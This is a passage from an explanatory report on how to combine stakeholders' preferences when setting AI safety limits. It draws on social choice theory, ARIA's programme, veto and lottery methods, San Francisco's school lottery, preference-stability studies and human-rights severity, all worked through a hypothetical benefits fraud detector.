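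Designers usually give up the condition that the ranking of two options must not depend on the others. If the agency asked people to rank three fraud detectors, withdrawing one that had no chance of winning could change which of the other two came first. This is a drawback, but an agency that knows about it can take precautions, such as fixing the list before anyone votes.

Arrow's theorem is less of an obstacle when the agency is setting a single number. If each respondent has a favourite limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it, majority preferences cannot cycle, and no majority prefers another limit to the median favourite. Summing utilities also avoids the theorem, because utilities contain information that rankings lack. Either way, the agency has to assume something about people's preferences that could be false.

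In a separate result from the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that every reasonable voting rule for three or more options sometimes gives someone a reason to vote strategically, which means misreporting their preferences to get a better outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate a chatbot's answer out of ten. Their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 she wanted. The median stays at 6 whatever rating she gives.

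The benefits agency would face the same problem if it used the mean. If the taxpayers guessed the other answers correctly, they could all report 7.25% instead of 5% and raise the mean from 3.65% to 5%. Claimants could retaliate by answering 0. Under the median, the taxpayers already get the 5% limit they want, and the 40 others cannot change it by exaggerating.

The median has this protection only if each person wants the result to be as close as possible to her true answer. That may not be so for the agency's question. A claimant who would tolerate a rate of 2% would probably prefer no wrongful pauses at all, and under the unanimity rule she could get that result by answering 0. If the agency wants to rely on the theorem about the median, it should explain how much more fraud the system would miss under a stricter limit, then ask people which limit they would choose.

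The drawback of this protection is that the median is just as insensitive to honest answers at the extremes as to dishonest ones. The disabled claimants get 5% whether they ask for 0.5% or 4%, and they would still get 5% if a wrongful pause left them unable to buy food.

### An AI system as a social choice function

A vote on one limit leaves most of a system's behaviour undecided. Bachmann and colleagues therefore apply social choice theory to the system as a whole:

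f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

The system f takes an input X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n stakeholders, and produces an outcome Y. For the benefits agency, X could be a claim and Y the decision to pay or pause it. Each stakeholder's preferences could be written principles that a model uses to predict which of two outcomes the stakeholder would prefer. Bachmann and colleagues do not count the organisation that controls the system as a stakeholder, because it decides the form of f.

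Mathematically, f now resembles a voting rule, so researchers can test it for the properties they expect of one. One such property is anonymity, which means that the outcome does not depend on who holds which preferences. Anonymity alone is a poor test, because a system that ignores everybody passes it. Anonymity also rules out giving extra consideration to people the system affects more.

Participation means that nobody gets an outcome she likes less because she stated her preferences. A system might easily violate this condition by using what people reveal to carry out its own task at their expense. For example, a fraud detector might treat a claimant's request for a lenient limit as a reason to suspect her.

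Unanimity requires the system not to choose an outcome if every stakeholder prefers another available one. Pareto efficiency is stricter and excludes an outcome if another available one is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. Neither property guarantees fairness, because an outcome can be Pareto efficient even if it is ideal for one stakeholder and terrible for everyone else.

Modern AI systems are too complex and unpredictable for researchers to prove that they always have these properties. Bachmann and colleagues propose counting violations instead. To test participation, a researcher could run the system on many inputs, with and without each person's preferences, and record how often taking part made the outcome worse for that person. To test unanimity, the researcher could compare the system's normal output with its output when it ignores everyone's preferences. If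 all the stakeholders prefer the output that ignores them, consulting them made the outcome worse. The researcher could also check whether the same group keeps losing over a long series of decisions. One standard is that a group making up 10% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least 10% of decisions.

Bachmann and colleagues have not yet applied these tests to a real system, and they say suitable benchmarks still have to be developed. They also leave open who the stakeholders are and how people without technical knowledge can form useful preferences. The proposal weakens one argument for aggregation, that it provably resists exaggeration. Mathematicians can prove this for a median, but for a large AI system that takes account of people's preferences, they may only be able to measure how often it fails.

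### ARIA's programme

ARIA has funded some of the most direct work on aggregation for safety specifications. Its October 2024 call for proposals sought ways to help diverse groups deliberate about acceptable risk, as well as "quantitative bargaining solutions", meaning mathematical methods for reaching a collective choice when people's goals and tolerance for risk cannot be reconciled. ARIA offered £3.4 million for two to six teams to work for up to 18 months from March 2025. It planned to spend another £1 million later to study how the resulting systems affect society.

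The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning. The leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to the programme's mathematical tools. It later made cybersecurity the main application. According to its programme page, it also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though existing projects would finish.

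Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, set out the new plans in May 2026. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", systems that check its behaviour against specifications. She now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. Preference aggregation remains one of the programme's aims, including when information about people's preferences is incomplete. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

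Markus Brill's project, Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems, has produced theorems, algorithms and experiments on existing or synthetic data. In one of its papers, Dong and colleagues identify three reasons to exclude an option from collective consent: too few people accept it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. A majority threshold addresses only the first. To protect minorities, they adapt the proportional veto, an older idea that lets a group block a share of the options proportional to its size. A group can block an option only if all its members find it unacceptable and agree that enough of the other options are better.

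Suppose the agency in the benefits survey considers ten limits, from 0.5% to 5% in half-point steps, and the 40 claimants, including those with disabilities, all prefer lower limits. A majority threshold would accept all ten, since even 5% has the support of 60 respondents. Under the proportional veto, the 40 claimants can block 4%, 4.5% and 5%.

Dong and colleagues favour a variant, the approval-weighted veto, that compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who accept the option. This lets the 40 claimants block every limit above 2%. If the agency also excludes options that are clearly worse than another, only 0.5% remains, because it is the only limit that everybody accepts.

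Dong and colleagues also tested the rules on five datasets. One contained 319 cases in which people had judged four AI-generated answers to an ethical question. In 50 of these cases, the majority threshold let through an answer that a minority could have blocked under the proportional veto. In 52 cases, the proportional veto let through an answer that fewer than half the participants accepted. The approval-weighted veto made neither error in any dataset, as the theorems guarantee. These results assume that people answer truthfully, and Dong and colleagues leave strategic voting under their rules to future work.

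### Deployments that every party accepts

Some organisations release an AI system only if every reviewer approves it. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study how to find a deployment that passes. Goldberg is a member of Brill's team. The developer has several versions of a system and can send each request to one of them at random. Choo and colleagues call such a mixture a lottery. If version j handles a share xⱼ of the requests and party i gives that version a score of uᵢⱼ, she accepts the mixture when:

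x₁uᵢ₁ + x₂uᵢ₂ + … + xₘuᵢₘ ≥ τᵢ

Here m is the number of versions and τᵢ is her minimum standard.

A mixture of versions can satisfy all parties even when no single version does. In one of their examples, each of three versions is unacceptable to at least one of three parties, but sending 25% of requests to the first version, 60% to the second and 15% to the third satisfies all three parties. The first party scores the versions 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 and requires an average of at least 0.6, and the mixture averages 0.64.

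The parties do not have to reveal their scores or standards, because the algorithm proposes mixtures and they answer only yes or no. When a party rejects a proposal, the algorithm queries her about each version separately. It then takes a version she accepts and one she rejects, and varies the proportions to find the point at which her answer changes. By repeating this with other pairs, it works out exactly which mixtures she would accept. It does this only for parties who reject a proposal, which can greatly reduce the number of questions. The algorithm either finds a mixture that everyone accepts or proves that none exists. If none exists, the developer knows to build a safer version or add new protections instead of continuing to search.

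Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, consider what to do when no mixture of options satisfies every stakeholder. They imagine a cautious chatbot that gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts but refuses 15% of harmless requests, and a permissive one with rates of 0.9% and 3%. A safety team allows at most 0.5% harmful replies, and a customer allows at most 10% refusals. Neither chatbot meets both limits, but sending 55% of conversations to the cautious one and the rest to the permissive one does, with rates of 0.46% and 9.6%. If a regulator then lowers the limit on harmful replies to 0.3%, at least 75% of conversations must go to the cautious chatbot, but the customer's limit allows no more than about 58%, so no mixture satisfies everyone.

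One response is to choose the mixture that the fewest parties reject, which is the aim in a companion paper, *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026). However, counting rejections treats a narrow miss and a large one as equal. Teh and Goldberg instead measure how far a mixture is from being acceptable to each party, and call this distance vᵢ. They then minimise a combined figure:

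Vₚ = ((v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the average violation. As p increases, the largest violation matters more, and in the limit only the largest counts. The developer has to choose p, and that choice determines how far small gains for many parties can justify a large violation for another.

The method has other limits. Yes-or-no answers do not always reveal the size of a violation, and the main results assume that each party answers consistently, which suits automated tests better than people. The distances measure how far a mixture is from the edge of what a party would accept, not how badly it would hurt her. The model also assumes that people care only about averages, but a claimant might reasonably object to a lottery that could assign her to a harsher fraud detector, even if the overall rate of wrongful pauses met her limit.

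Suppose the taxpayers in the benefits agency example also want the system to catch a minimum share of fraud. A cautious detector wrongly pauses 0.1% of legitimate claims and catches 30% of fraud, while an aggressive one wrongly pauses 4.1% and catches 80%. To keep the average wrongful-pause rate within the disabled claimants' limit of 0.5%, the agency can send at most a tenth of claims to the aggressive detector, which catches 35% of fraud overall. If the taxpayers require 35%, this mixture satisfies everyone. If they require 50%, no mixture of the two detectors does, and the agency has to build a better detector or decide whose requirement to break.

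## What affected people know that a ballot does not record

A ballot that asks people to rank options or name a limit records which outcome they want, but not why they want it, what stopped them from choosing something else, or what they would have added to the list. Supporters of engagement think these omissions matter because the people at risk often know how a harm would happen. San Francisco has used a ballot of this kind to assign children to public schools since 2011, and parents there have described in some detail what it leaves out.

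### San Francisco's school lottery

Most American school districts assign children by address, so segregated neighbourhoods produce segregated schools. The San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) hoped that letting families choose would create more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. Each family ranks as many schools as it likes, and an algorithm assigns places to satisfy the rankings as efficiently as possible. When a school has too many applicants, some children have priority, including younger siblings of current pupils and children from areas with low test scores. A random draw settles ties, which is why parents call the system a lottery.

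Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, interviewed San Francisco parents and studied the district's policy documents. Families had 72 elementary schools to choose from, and parents found researching them slow and frustrating. Many toured several schools and struggled with disorganised information online. They often relied on what other parents told them. White, well-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly preferred a few schools they considered the best, which often had more white, well-off pupils. Parents without a car, or without time to commute with their child, had fewer real options because the district ran few suitable school buses.

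A parent who ranks the nearest school first may like it, or may have no way of getting her child to a better one. Choosing a school further away is also ambiguous. SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* (2026) includes a school board member's remark that applying elsewhere is a preference in some neighbourhoods, and in others "a way out" of a school that lacks what it needs. Two families could submit identical rankings for these two reasons.

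The ballot also gave parents no way to ask for a better school nearby, because the algorithm receives only a list of schools from each parent. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council complained that pupils had to leave their communities to find good schools, and wanted high-quality programmes in the neighbourhoods that lacked them. Adlah Chisti, a parent quoted in KALW's *The end of the San Francisco enrollment lottery* (2026), takes two buses to get her child to a school outside her neighbourhood. She said many schools in the southeast of the city have no counsellors or social workers on site.

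In December 2018 the school board voted unanimously to start developing a new system (SFUSD, 2018). Families were unhappy with the lottery, and the district had clear evidence that it was not meeting its goals. Robertson and Salehi explain that families' rankings were segregated by race and income, so schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice. Most children who had priority because of where they lived got their first choice, but many of them still enrolled in under-served schools.

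Replacing the lottery has taken much longer than the board intended. The board adopted a system of zones in 2020 but never put it into effect, and the lottery is still in use. On 13 October 2026 the board voted to move to neighbourhood schools instead. SFUSD (2026) expects a final vote in April 2027 and expects the new system to take its first pupils in the 2028–29 school year.

The continuing segregation is weak evidence against ballots. District staff who reviewed years of work on zones concluded that assignment rules alone can do little to change diversity, so a different way of asking parents might not have helped much. The interviews are better evidence because they show what parents knew but could not put on the form, though Robertson and Salehi do not report how many parents they spoke to.

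### Fixed and complete preferences

Robertson and Salehi use the case to reject three assumptions they find in preference-based systems: that each person has fixed preferences over the available options, that these preferences contain everything relevant about the person's values, needs and goals, and that some way of aggregating them shows what is best for the group.

San Francisco's parents, choosing among 72 schools, formed their rankings from tours, websites and friends' opinions. Many then staunchly defended their ranking as the best reflection of their child's interests. The rankings left out buses and counsellors, and combining them produced effects that no family had asked for. According to SFUSD's *What's Happening With Student Assignment*, elementary schools ranged from about 100 to nearly 700 pupils. Because budgets depended on enrolment, the emptier schools had to spend time and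 money marketing themselves to parents.

Robertson and Salehi write about an algorithm that gives each child a separate place, whereas a safety specification sets one limit for everybody. Their objection to aggregation itself is therefore harder to apply to specifications, particularly under rules that let a minority block an option, such as those of Dong and colleagues. Their doubts about whether preferences are fixed and complete apply more directly, because any aggregation rule depends on what people put into it. They think preference surveys can build trust when participants have roughly equal power and resources, and they do not want to abolish them.

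### Asking the same question again

If preferences are fixed, people should give the same answer when asked the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Participants made 60 of these choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, in a varying order to make them harder to recognise. The researchers intended three of these pairs to be easy and three to divide opinion.

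Many participants dropped out, so the results cover 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second. On the easy pairs, people chose the same patient at least 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they changed their answers about 10–18% of the time across the two studies, and 12–14% of the time in the second. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the second study gave the same answer every time a pair was repeated.

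Haste does not seem to explain the changed answers, since people in the larger study took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They also changed their minds more often when, judging by their other answers, they gave the two patients similar priority. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed about 80% of the time, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the method, since models of an artificial participant that always followed the same rules agreed only 89% of the time.

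A larger follow-up by several of the same researchers had similar results. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Six repeated pairs each appeared twice per session. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models trained on participants' answers predicted less consistent people's choices less accurately, and their accuracy for the least consistent group generally fell over time.

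Some participants came to rely more heavily on whichever factor they considered most important. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A designer would want to ignore the change in the first case and respect it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone which had happened. They recommend also collecting people's reasons. This supports engagement, although neither study tested whether people are more consistent in conversation.

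The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. A claimant who could lose her rent money may hold a firmer view than a participant choosing between fictional patients.

Aggregation can cancel out some of this inconsistency. In the benefits survey, the median was 5% because 60 of the 100 respondents gave that answer. If 11 of them said 2% on another day and nobody else changed, the median would fall to 2%. But if 7 of the other respondents also moved up to 5%, it would stay at 5%. A close result may still be unreliable. In one pair in the kidney study, one patient received 53% of all choices, but people changed their answers about 14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues doubt that the group really preferred this patient. For decisions this serious, they advise asking the same people again at a different time.

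### Where the wrongful pauses fall

Even a stable answer can omit the most important fact, such as who bears the errors. Suppose the benefits agency adopts the median limit of 5% and receives 1,000 legitimate applications, 100 of them from disabled claimants. The limit allows 50 wrongful pauses. If all 50 fall on disabled claimants, half of that group lose their payments while the system still meets its specification.

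The overall rate is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their size:

0.9 × (rate for others) + 0.1 × (rate for disabled claimants) ≤ 0.05

If the rate for others is zero, the rate for disabled claimants can be as high as 50%. In general, a group that submits a share g of legitimate applications can face a rate of up to L/g under an overall limit of L. Small groups therefore have the least protection. An overall limit of 5% would allow the system to pause every legitimate application from a group that submits 5% or less of the total.

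A disabled claimant may know why the errors would fall on people like her. Suppose she works when she is well enough, and her insurer refunds her medical costs in irregular lump sums. Her bank account shows almost nothing for two months and then a large deposit, which is also what undeclared earnings look like. In the survey, she gave 0.5% as the highest overall error rate she would accept. The agency can see from this that she wants a stricter limit than the taxpayers do, but it could not have learned about the refunds from any percentage she gave.

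Once she explains, the agency can add a separate limit:

P(pause | legitimate claim from a disabled claimant) ≤ 0.005

The verifier can then check this limit only if the world model distinguishes disabled claimants from others. Tightening the overall limit instead would probably make the system miss a lot of fraud. To guarantee disabled claimants a rate of 0.5% even if every error fell on them, the agency would need an overall limit of 0.05%, or one wrongful pause in 2,000 legitimate applications.

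Her explanation may also lead to a better solution than a separate limit. The agency could stop the detector from treating insurance refunds as income, which would help everyone with irregular medical payments, whether or not the agency records them as disabled.

A statistician might have found the problem without talking to anybody, by running the detector on past applications that the agency knew were legitimate and comparing error rates between groups. But she would have had to think of comparing the right groups, and people with irregular medical refunds are not an obvious category to someone who has never had one.

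### Can a better survey capture this?

Supporters of aggregation could fairly reply that the agency asked a bad question. It could have asked for a separate limit for each group, or let people choose what to measure. Bachmann and colleagues would go further and let people vote on whether to build a system at all, and on what kinds of data its developers may use. Claimants could then vote to keep bank deposits out of the fraud detector. Robertson and Salehi similarly suggest letting parents say how much they care about distance or language programmes, instead of ranking schools by name, and give their views on which children should have priority.

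These improvements would have captured some of what San Francisco's parents told interviewers. But respondents can vote for a separate limit only if someone has put it on the list. If the agency lists age groups and regions but not disability, the claimants face the same problem as before, so somebody has to learn about the refunds before the agency finalises the questions.

A comment box might be enough, but only if someone reads the comments and can change the options. The claimant could describe her refunds in three sentences, and an official who read them could add a new measure. But if the agency uses a language model to convert comments into ratings, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest, her explanation could be counted as another vote for 0.5%. A survey whose comments are read and can change the options is a simple form of engagement, though it still lacks the follow-up questions an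 interviewer could ask.

If people deliberated before the vote, claimants could explain the problem to taxpayers. Some taxpayers might lower their answers on learning that 5% overall could mean half of all disabled claimants. Bachmann and colleagues accept that people often need deliberative councils, or some other chance to learn and debate, before they can form useful preferences.

Deliberation works only if at least one participant has the relevant experience. If 1% of the population has irregular medical income, a random sample of 100 people has about a 37% chance of including nobody who does. The organiser would have to seek out such people, as the OECD expects companies to do for those most vulnerable to harm.

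San Francisco's latest survey on school admissions shows that a questionnaire can capture more when the organiser asks broader questions. According to World Journal's *舊金山小學入學制度將改革 家長擔心新制更糟*, a Chinese-language news report, 82% of the 2,978 respondents favoured a guaranteed place at a nearby school, while 96% thought it just as important to be able to choose the school that best suited their child. 65% were unsure whether the district would invest in neighbourhood schools.

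A survey can record distrust and conflicting wishes if the organiser already knows to ask about them. It can also show how common a problem is, which a conversation with one claimant cannot. The case for engagement is therefore strongest before the survey, when the organiser is still deciding what to ask.

### When the organiser sets the agenda

Engagement loses this advantage if the company decides in advance what people may discuss. In San Francisco, the school board had narrowed its choice to two plans by October 2026. Both guaranteed a place at a neighbourhood school, but the first let families apply to any other school in the city and the second only to citywide programmes. The board later backed the second plan, although 71% of the families surveyed favoured the first and 48% supported the second (Maxwell, 2026, *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System*).

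Many parents wanted to discuss other issues. Roberto Guzman Rivera, whose child attends a school in the district, asked why officials were not concentrating on absenteeism, suspensions, literacy and staffing. The director of Coleman Advocates, a local children's organisation, called for town hall meetings in addition to the survey to find out what families needed.

Meetings might not have changed the agenda, though. The district had already held 12 community workshops while developing its 2020 policy, according to SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* (2023). At workshops in the Bayview, a neighbourhood in the southeast, families said the assignment rules would matter far less if every school were good. The district learned what the ballot could not record, but the board then adopted another set of assignment rules. In August 2026 board members asked staff to bring back what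 families had said in past years instead of starting again. The district now says it will invest in every neighbourhood, beginning with the most underserved, but Chisti told KALW that parents had been waiting years for this.

Ed Parillon, a member of a school district advisory committee, made a harsher complaint about a survey on school closures. He told Mission Local that it was "essentially manufacturing consent for closing schools". The survey asked parents about "excellence", and Parillon had warned that the proposed measures largely reflected family income and could not show whether a school should stay open. The district went ahead anyway. A company could likewise manufacture consent for an AI system by holding meetings where residents could discuss its error rate but not whether to use it. Such meetings would come too late to meet the OECD's standard, but the company would still be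 the one arranging them.

The choice of participants also affects what the organiser hears. Parents who have no time to tour schools are unlikely to have time for evening workshops, so Robertson and Salehi recommend short meetings and help with transport and childcare. Not everything participants say is useful knowledge. Well-off families in San Francisco resisted the district's efforts to broaden access to popular schools, and a workshop made up of such families would probably have reproduced the bias in the rankings.

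People also need to know something about the system to say how it might harm them. The disabled claimant knows that her refunds are irregular but not that the detector checks bank deposits. If the agency tells her only that the detector checks for suspicious activity, she has no reason to mention the refunds in a meeting or a comment box. The agency may be reluctant to say more because fraudsters could use the information. It could instead invite some claimants to run their own records through a test version and discuss the results with them.

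In 2014 Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, showed district decision-makers in San Francisco a simulation of a proposal to give local children priority over children from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulation indicated that the change would hold back progress towards equal access, which influenced their decision to reject it. Robertson and Salehi want families to have such tools too. A parent can describe her own two bus rides, but she would need a simulation to see how a new rule would affect other children in the city.

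## Whose interests count for more, and what cannot be outvoted

Even if the benefits agency learns from claimants exactly how a wrongful pause would harm each group, it still has to decide how much that harm counts against what everyone else wants. Human rights due diligence starts with the people who stand to suffer most. Most aggregation rules count each participant once, so the 60 taxpayers in the survey outweigh the 10 disabled claimants no matter how badly a pause would harm the claimants.

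### How severity sets priorities

The official commentary that Shift reproduces gives three measures of severity: scale (how grave a harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediable character (how hard it is to undo). Under the United Nations guide, scope includes people who will feel the harm only later, as with slow environmental damage. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to a position as good as the one they were in before.

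In the benefits example, a taxpayer pays slightly more if the system misses some fraud. A claimant whose payment stops may miss her rent and lose her flat. The agency can send her the money a month later, but it may not be able to get the flat back.

Unless the law specifies another order, a company should address its most severe harms first, partly because delay can make them harder to put right. Severity is relative to the company's other effects on human rights, so this applies even to a company that does little damage.

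The UN Global Compact, in *HRDD Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026), advises companies to rank the risks of technology by severity and likelihood together, while the commentary mentions only severity at this point. The difference could matter for AI, because a company that multiplied the two might rank a very small chance of many deaths below a common nuisance.

A severity ranking gives the agency a reason to deal with lost payments before slow telephone lines, but it does not determine whether the limit on wrongful pauses should be 0.5% or 2%. The Principles also contain no formula for weighing the three criteria against each other. One eviction is more serious than one late payment, but the Principles do not establish how it compares with a thousand late payments that the agency corrects within a week.

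Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company's good works do not make up for a failure to respect human rights elsewhere. The commentary is about voluntary projects, not votes, but the same idea would count against adding up utilities, which lets enough small savings for taxpayers outweigh an eviction.

### When a minority loses more than its share

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows that one well-known method of counting everyone equally gives a small group less than a proportionate share of influence. The method draws on the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other researchers proposed describing each participant by a list of weights, such as how much a pedestrian's life matters compared with a passenger's, then averaging the lists and having the car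 follow the result.

Feffer and colleagues did not reanalyse the answers. They built a mathematical model with a majority and a minority, in which everyone in a group has the same weights. Each group's weights form an arrow, and the angle between the two arrows determines how often the groups disagree. At 90° they disagree about half of all choices, and at 180° about all of them. The average is a third arrow somewhere between the two. If α is the minority's share of the population, θ the angle between the groups and φ the angle between the average and the majority, the minority wins this share of the disputes:

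φ / θ, where tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

Applying the formula to minorities of 10% and 40% gives these results:

| Choices on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 10% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 9.7% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 37.4% |
| 83% | 2.3% | 25.5% |

The minority does worst when it disagrees most with the majority. If the two groups' arrows point in nearly opposite directions, adding the minority's arrow mostly shortens the majority's and hardly turns it. Only the direction affects the car's choices, so the minority's votes have little effect on them.

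These figures apply when people answer honestly. If people answer strategically, the majority can exaggerate its differences with the minority until the average matches what the majority wants. A 10% minority can turn the average by at most about 6° from whatever the majority reports, so the majority can cancel this out by exaggerating slightly. Feffer and colleagues proved that in any stable outcome, where neither group can do better by changing its answer, the majority wins every dispute. No stable outcome exists if the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed.

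Taking the median of each weight separately is no better for the minority, because the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one participant at random and following her preferences would give the minority its proportional share on average, and nobody would have a reason to lie. But it would leave a major decision to luck and ignore everyone else's answers.

Real groups are less uniform than those in the model. The result also does not apply to the agency's survey, where people name a single number. If the agency took the mean of those numbers, the 10 disabled claimants would have exactly a tenth of the influence. The danger is greater for a system that learns general weights from many people and applies them to thousands of different cases.

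Feffer and colleagues judge the method by whether a minority wins disputes in proportion to its size. Severity is a more demanding standard. Someone who follows the Guiding Principles would want disabled claimants to win far more than a tenth of disputes about losing rent money, but might accept them losing every dispute about the colour of the form.

### What a majority label leaves out

Developers often pay people to label chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe, then keep the majority's label. In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2024) studied how this affects safety labels from a demographically diverse group. The labels contradicted one another. Existing ways of combining them left the contradictions in place and erased intersectional differences, which depend on a combination of characteristics such as gender and ethnicity. When Yang and colleagues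 used measures of social welfare instead, they could see the relative disadvantage to minority groups.

Later work better shows how large the differences are. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts related to gender. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on the ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating. Some of this gain could come from having more data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 answers.

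In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for safety judgements that are lost when the majority's label is used. They trained simple models to predict each demographic group's labels from a conversation's content, and compared them with a model of the overall majority. For most groups, they found rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe and the majority considered safe. One comparison between groups involved a chatbot that suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators labelled this unsafe, perhaps because it resembled medical advice, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

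Despite these differences between demographic groups, people within each group also disagree. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement about toxicity within each group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An earlier paper, *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), reported that agreement with the combined label averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. This gap was statistically significant but small compared with the variation among individuals, and the gap between men and women was not significant.

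Some disagreement is also just error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, warns that when only three people label a post, a two-to-one split may mean one of them misread it.

The studies therefore show that majority labels hide some real differences of opinion, but not that the people who hold the hidden opinions would suffer most. A group that calls more answers toxic may be more exposed to harm from them, or may only have stricter standards. An agency that wanted to weight severe harm more heavily could not derive the weights from data like these.

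### Decisions that come before the vote

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that the designers of an AI system have to settle three matters before they can aggregate anyone's views: standing (whose views to include), measurement (how to find out what those people think), and aggregation (how to combine their answers). (This Baum is not Steingrüber's co-author.) Designers cannot leave these matters to a vote, because no vote can be held until they are settled. Similarly, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

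Standing, or whose preferences are counted, can decide the result by itself. Seth Baum imagines a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. It would tend to go faster and use more energy, because the people harmed by the pollution have no say. Children under 15, about a quarter of humanity, seldom have a vote. In the agency's survey, leaving out the taxpayers would lower the median to 2%.

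The way people's views are measured matters because those views are not always consistent. A review of 41 studies of how people value the future found discount rates from −6%, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worth nothing. Some of the variation came from how researchers asked the question. Similarly, if an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learned from her driving would behave differently from one that learned from her answers about how she ought to drive.

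Aggregating preferences by giving each person one vote can lead to a tyranny of the majority, but the alternatives also have dangers. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from anyone who talked to it, as often as they liked, and a vocal minority on Twitter soon taught it obscenities.

Seth Baum concludes that aggregation only reduces how much designers impose their own ethics on everyone else. He does not think designers can escape the problem by choosing an ethical theory themselves, because they would still have to decide whose welfare the theory covers.

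His argument seems to apply to corporate consultation too, although he is not writing about it. A company that engages people decides whom to invite, how to listen and what to do when they disagree. The Guiding Principles help with the first decision by directing the company to the people most at risk, but they help much less with handling disagreement.

### Weighting the benefits survey

Supporters of aggregation can reply that votes don't have to be equal. If a wrongful pause is much worse for disabled claimants, the agency can count each of their answers several times. It can then find the weighted median by putting all the answers in order and locating the point with half the total weight on either side.

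Let each disabled claimant count w times and everyone else once. The limit falls to 2% when the claimants together outweigh the taxpayers:

10w + 30 > 60, so w > 3

It falls to 0.5% when the disabled claimants outweigh everybody else:

10w > 90, so w > 9

| Weight of each disabled claimant | Weighted median | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.65% |
| 4 | 2% | 2.92% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.16% |

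The weighted mean falls more gradually. Each disabled claimant would have to count 54 times to bring it down to 1%.

The reply works in the sense that, for each limit people asked for, some weight produces it. Any weight between 3 and 9 gives a median of 2%, so officials can agree on that limit without settling whether the right weight is 4 or 8. If a manager instead gives extra consideration to vulnerable people in her head, outsiders cannot check whether a different weight would have changed the result.

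However, the agency needs a reason for choosing a number in that range. It cannot simply convert severity into a weight, because severity includes the number of people affected, and the survey already counts people. Each person's weight should depend only on how grave the harm is and how hard it is to undo. Giving other claimants extra weight can also raise the weight that disabled claimants need. If the agency counts each of the 30 non-disabled claimants twice, the disabled claimants need a weight above 12 to obtain 0.5%, because those extra votes favour 2%.

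Evidence can narrow the range. Housing advisers might estimate how often a missed payment leads to eviction, and doctors how often it leads to a hospital stay, but they could not establish how many taxpayers' small losses equal one eviction. Some people would reject that question because, as Seth Baum points out, many hold "protected" values that they refuse to trade for anything else. If designers measured the strength of these values, they could find it infinite on both sides of a dispute, and capping it would distort people's views.

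Nobody is an obvious choice to set the weight. In a vote of all 100 respondents, the taxpayers could keep it below 3 and preserve their 5% limit, while the disabled claimants could choose 10 if they set it themselves. The agency also has an interest, because missed fraud comes out of its budget. A council with expert advisers, as Bachmann and colleagues suggest, would be less involved in the dispute, but somebody would have to choose its members. The agency could at least publish the weight and the reasons for it before the survey, then report how far the weight could change without affecting the limit. These steps would prevent the agency from adjusting the weight to get the result it wanted, but they would not show that the weight was right.

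### Weights, vetoes and floors

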